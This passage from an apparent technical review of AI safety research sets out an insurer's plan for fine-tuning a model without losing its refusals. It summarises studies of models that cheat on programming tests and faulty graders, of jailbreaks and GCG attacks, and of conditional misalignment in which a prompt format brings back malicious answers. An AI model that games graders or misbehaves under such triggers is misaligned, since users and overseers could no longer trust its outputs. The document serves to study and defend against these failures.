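$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta; s_{\text{train}}) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}}, x) \,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}}, x)\right)\right]$$

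The insurer could include ordinary conversation and harmful requests among the prompts $x$. If the model then refused fewer of the harmful requests, the training loss would rise directly.

In one test, the team trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins in its answers whenever the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, the model also mentioned goblins in 39.4% of its answers under other system prompts. The penalty cut that rate to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. A simpler method worked just as well. The team sampled the original model's answers under the default prompt and mixed them into the training data, which cut the rate under other prompts to 4.0%. This kind of replay needs no second model during training.

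The penalty did less to contain cheating on programming tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced cheating under other prompts from 87.1% to 24.5%.

The method also worked in reinforcement learning with a faulty grader that accepted fake solutions. Ordinary training produced cheating in 42 to 55% of answers, depending on the system prompt, and the new method reduced this to at most 0.2%. A standard KL penalty on the training prompts also stopped the cheating, but accuracy under the training prompt rose only from 38.0% to 40.7%, compared with 44.2% for the new method. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the accuracy advantage is less certain than the drop in cheating.

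These experiments show that the method can confine a habit the data teaches, but nobody has tested whether it preserves refusals during training on digits or codes. Still, it seems a better fit for the insurer than liminal training, because it can protect the behavior the insurer cares about instead of the predictions for claim codes.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned 120 models under different system prompts. They found that the more a prompt's internal representation differed from the default prompt's before training, the more the new behavior stayed confined to that prompt (average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). The insurer should therefore train under a distinctive system prompt and use it only for claims. Earlier fine-tuning without a system prompt can weaken this protection. After such training on the goblin data, sycophancy later taught under other prompts spread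 more widely.

Telling a damaged model to behave well in its system prompt only partly fixes it. A model trained to accept harmful requests still accepted 26.2% of them when instructed to refuse, whereas the original model accepted none, with or without the instruction.

### Replay and exposure during earlier training

The original developer can also make a behavior more durable before anyone else fine-tunes the model. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text, trained them on a second dataset, such as music, and then fine-tuned them on a third, such as chemistry. They then measured how well the models still predicted the second dataset.

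Replay and dropout both helped models of 135 million parameters keep more of what they had learned in the second stage. Replay here meant mixing 1% web text into that stage, while dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In models of a billion parameters, replay did less to preserve what they had learned in the second stage, but it still helped preserve what they had learned from the web text.

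The team's main intervention was to include some of the second-stage data in pretraining. Models with and without this early exposure did equally well right after the second stage, but the exposed models forgot less during the third. So a developer can't judge how durable a behavior is by testing it before release. When the team kept the total amount of second-stage data fixed, moving more of it into pretraining made performance worse right after the second stage but better after the third.

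The team explains the benefit with a simple linear network. Suppose that the strength of one feature is the product of two weights, $ab$, and that the second dataset calls for a strength of $s$. The gradient for the first weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\, \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - s)^2 = b\,(ab - s)$$

and the one for $b$ has the same form. If pretraining left both weights at zero, both gradients are zero and the feature can never develop. The second stage then has to alter features that other tasks also use, and later training overwrites those. Early exposure gets the specialized feature started. If the later data never activates it, its gradient is zero in the third stage and it survives.

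On this account, fine-tuning on digits should hardly affect a refusal that has its own features. But real networks don't separate their features this neatly. Feng and colleagues also tested ordinary text rather than near-empty data, and measured prediction loss rather than refusals. The insurer can't use early exposure either, because it would have to pretrain the model itself.

### A comparison of six objectives

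In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning on the same tasks. They trained adapters on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then tried five standard jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play an unrestricted assistant. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over training runs of different lengths.

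| Objective | Difference from ordinary SFT | After mathematics | After law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 8.5% | 12.3% |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| ORPO | Adds a term that favors safe over unsafe answers | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Puts a label such as "safe" before each prompt | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | Requests a bad behavior in half of the prompts | 10.1% | 11.8% |
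| KL penalty | Penalizes distance from the original model | 11.5% | 12.0% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the objective makes little difference in short runs but a large one in long runs, where ORPO and the KL penalty limit the harm. The averages support this for ORPO after mathematics. The KL penalty, however, has the highest rate in that column, and after training on law the objectives are too close to distinguish. Its weight was only 0.001, compared with 1 at the start of liminal training, so it may have been too weak to protect refusals. (The paper's formula also subtracts the penalty, which would reward the model for moving away from the original. This is presumably a misprint.)

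The KL penalty did better on a measure of agreement with manipulative and narcissistic statements. In long runs, ordinary SFT increased Llama's agreement, while models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no measurable change.

ORPO's advantage may come partly from its data. The team put unsafe answers among the rejected ones, so ORPO trained the model directly on safety as well as on the task. DPO also used such examples but did worse, so the data can't fully explain the advantage. ORPO's protection also came with lower accuracy. In the longest mathematics runs, its attack rate was slightly lower than inoculation prompting's (8.7% versus 9.3%), but its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 73.5%.

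All four tasks were ordinary. To train on a list of codes, ORPO would need a rejected answer for every prompt, and using a wrong code as that answer would teach the model nothing about safety. The insurer would have to add pairs of safe and unsafe answers, but it could add only safe answers to ordinary SFT with less effort.

### Restoring refusals without retraining

If a model has already lost refusals, a developer can try to put them back by editing its weights. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, first find a refusal direction $r$ in the original chat model. They then use it to edit some of the fine-tuned model's weight matrices, much as Glass and colleagues did to strengthen a behavior:

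$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W$$

The new part is the matrix $\Pi$, which keeps only the output directions that are most active on harmful requests. The edit changes an output $h$ to $h + \alpha\,(r \cdot \Pi h)\, r$, so it should push strongly toward refusal on harmful requests and weakly on harmless ones.

The team edited five public models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded when the team asked plainly, when it added words from GCG (a program that searches for text that stops a model from refusing), and when the requests were about the model's own field.

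| Model | Plain: before | After | GCG: before | After | Own field: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 0% | 66% | 1% | 71.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 0% | 36% | 0% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% | 0% | 31% | 6% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 0% | 66% | 43% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 0% | 62% | 47% | 8.5% | 7.1% |

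The edit made every model safer on at least two of these tests. But four of the five models already refused nearly all plain requests, so most of the gain is in resistance to attacks and in specialized requests. The table also lacks the original chat models' scores, so we can't tell how much safety the edit restored and how much it added.

The side effects were small. On 1,000 harmless instructions, false refusals rose by an average of 0.2 points and by at most 1.3. The finance version of Gemma, whose safety improved the most, lost 5 points on a reading test.

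The edit takes no training, but it needs the original model, a set of harmful prompts and separate tuning for each model. Nobody has tried it after training on near-empty data. It might work there, since Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusals could still recognize harmful requests, and the edit can act on that recognition. It would not restore a lost tone or correct a new tendency to give in to users.

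### Why the prompt format matters

A repaired model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that were trained on insecure code, which made them misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. One of these models gave no malicious answers to the standard test questions but gave some when a system prompt resembled the coding data. Similarly, a model trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code behaved well until a prompt asked it to write its answers as Python strings.

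The same problem affects inoculation prompting, which tries to keep a bad habit from spreading by explicitly asking for it during training. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers under an instruction to give "obviously wrong" ones. Afterward, it gave no malicious answers when it had no system prompt. It gave them 10.4% of the time with the original instruction and 2.4% of the time with a harmless instruction to give "obvious answers".

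These models were all trained on harmful data, and codes aren't harmful, but a model trained on codes could lose its refusals in the same conditional way. The insurer's model might refuse a harmful request on the help page but answer it when the system prompt contains an instruction to return only a record. Nief and colleagues found a similar gap in a model trained on number lists. The insurer has an advantage over someone searching for an unknown trigger because it knows exactly what its training prompts look like.

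### A test plan

The insurer should test the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, with the same settings and the same judge. The prompts should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, questions where a user disputes a correct answer, and ordinary requests for comparing the length and tone of replies. The insurer should run each prompt twice on each model, once in a plain chat and once in the claim format, because the format alone may change how often even the original model complies. It should count replies that are only a code separately from refusals and harmful answers.

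The insurer should also train two control models, a placebo on the same descriptions with the codes shuffled among them, and another on the original model's own replies to the descriptions. If both controls lose refusals, the training settings are probably at fault, and the insurer could try a lower learning rate. If only the placebo loses refusals, the cause is more likely the format or the unpredictable codes, and mixing in ordinary conversations may help more. For a model with public earlier checkpoints, the insurer could also calculate the reversion fraction, but it doesn't need that to decide whether the model is safe to use.

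The test needs enough prompts to detect a change that matters. Suppose that the true rate of unsafe answers doubles from 3% to 6%. With $n$ prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97 + 0.06 \times 0.94}{n}}$$

| Prompts per model | Standard error | Size of the rise in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 points | 1.0 | 18% |
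| 500 | 1.3 points | 2.3 | 63% |
| 750 | 1.1 points | 2.8 | 80% |

The last column is the chance that the observed rise will exceed 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. With 100 prompts, the insurer would most likely miss a doubling of unsafe answers. Even a perfect score on 100 prompts is weak evidence of safety, because a model with a true unsafe rate of 3% would score perfectly about 5% of the time.

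Giving both models the same prompts can make the comparison more precise if the insurer analyzes the answers in pairs. Pairing helps most when the fine-tuned model fails on every prompt that the original failed on, plus another 3% of the prompts. The rise in failures would then be 1.8 standard errors with 100 prompts and 3.9 with 500. Results for real models will usually fall between these figures and those in the table.

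Running 750 harmful prompts in two formats through the original model, the fine-tuned model and the two controls would produce 6,000 answers, which a judge model can rate cheaply. Repeating the training with a second seed would show whether the result depends on chance. Testing more behaviors raises the risk of false alarms. If the insurer tests ten unrelated behaviors at the 5% level and none has changed, it still has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should confirm any alarm on new prompts.

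The simplest fix may be to keep the fine-tuned model out of conversations. If the insurer trained a LoRA adapter, it can run one copy of the original model and switch the adapter on only for claims. Customers on the help page would then talk to the original model. The claims system would still need testing, because the descriptions it processes also come from customers.
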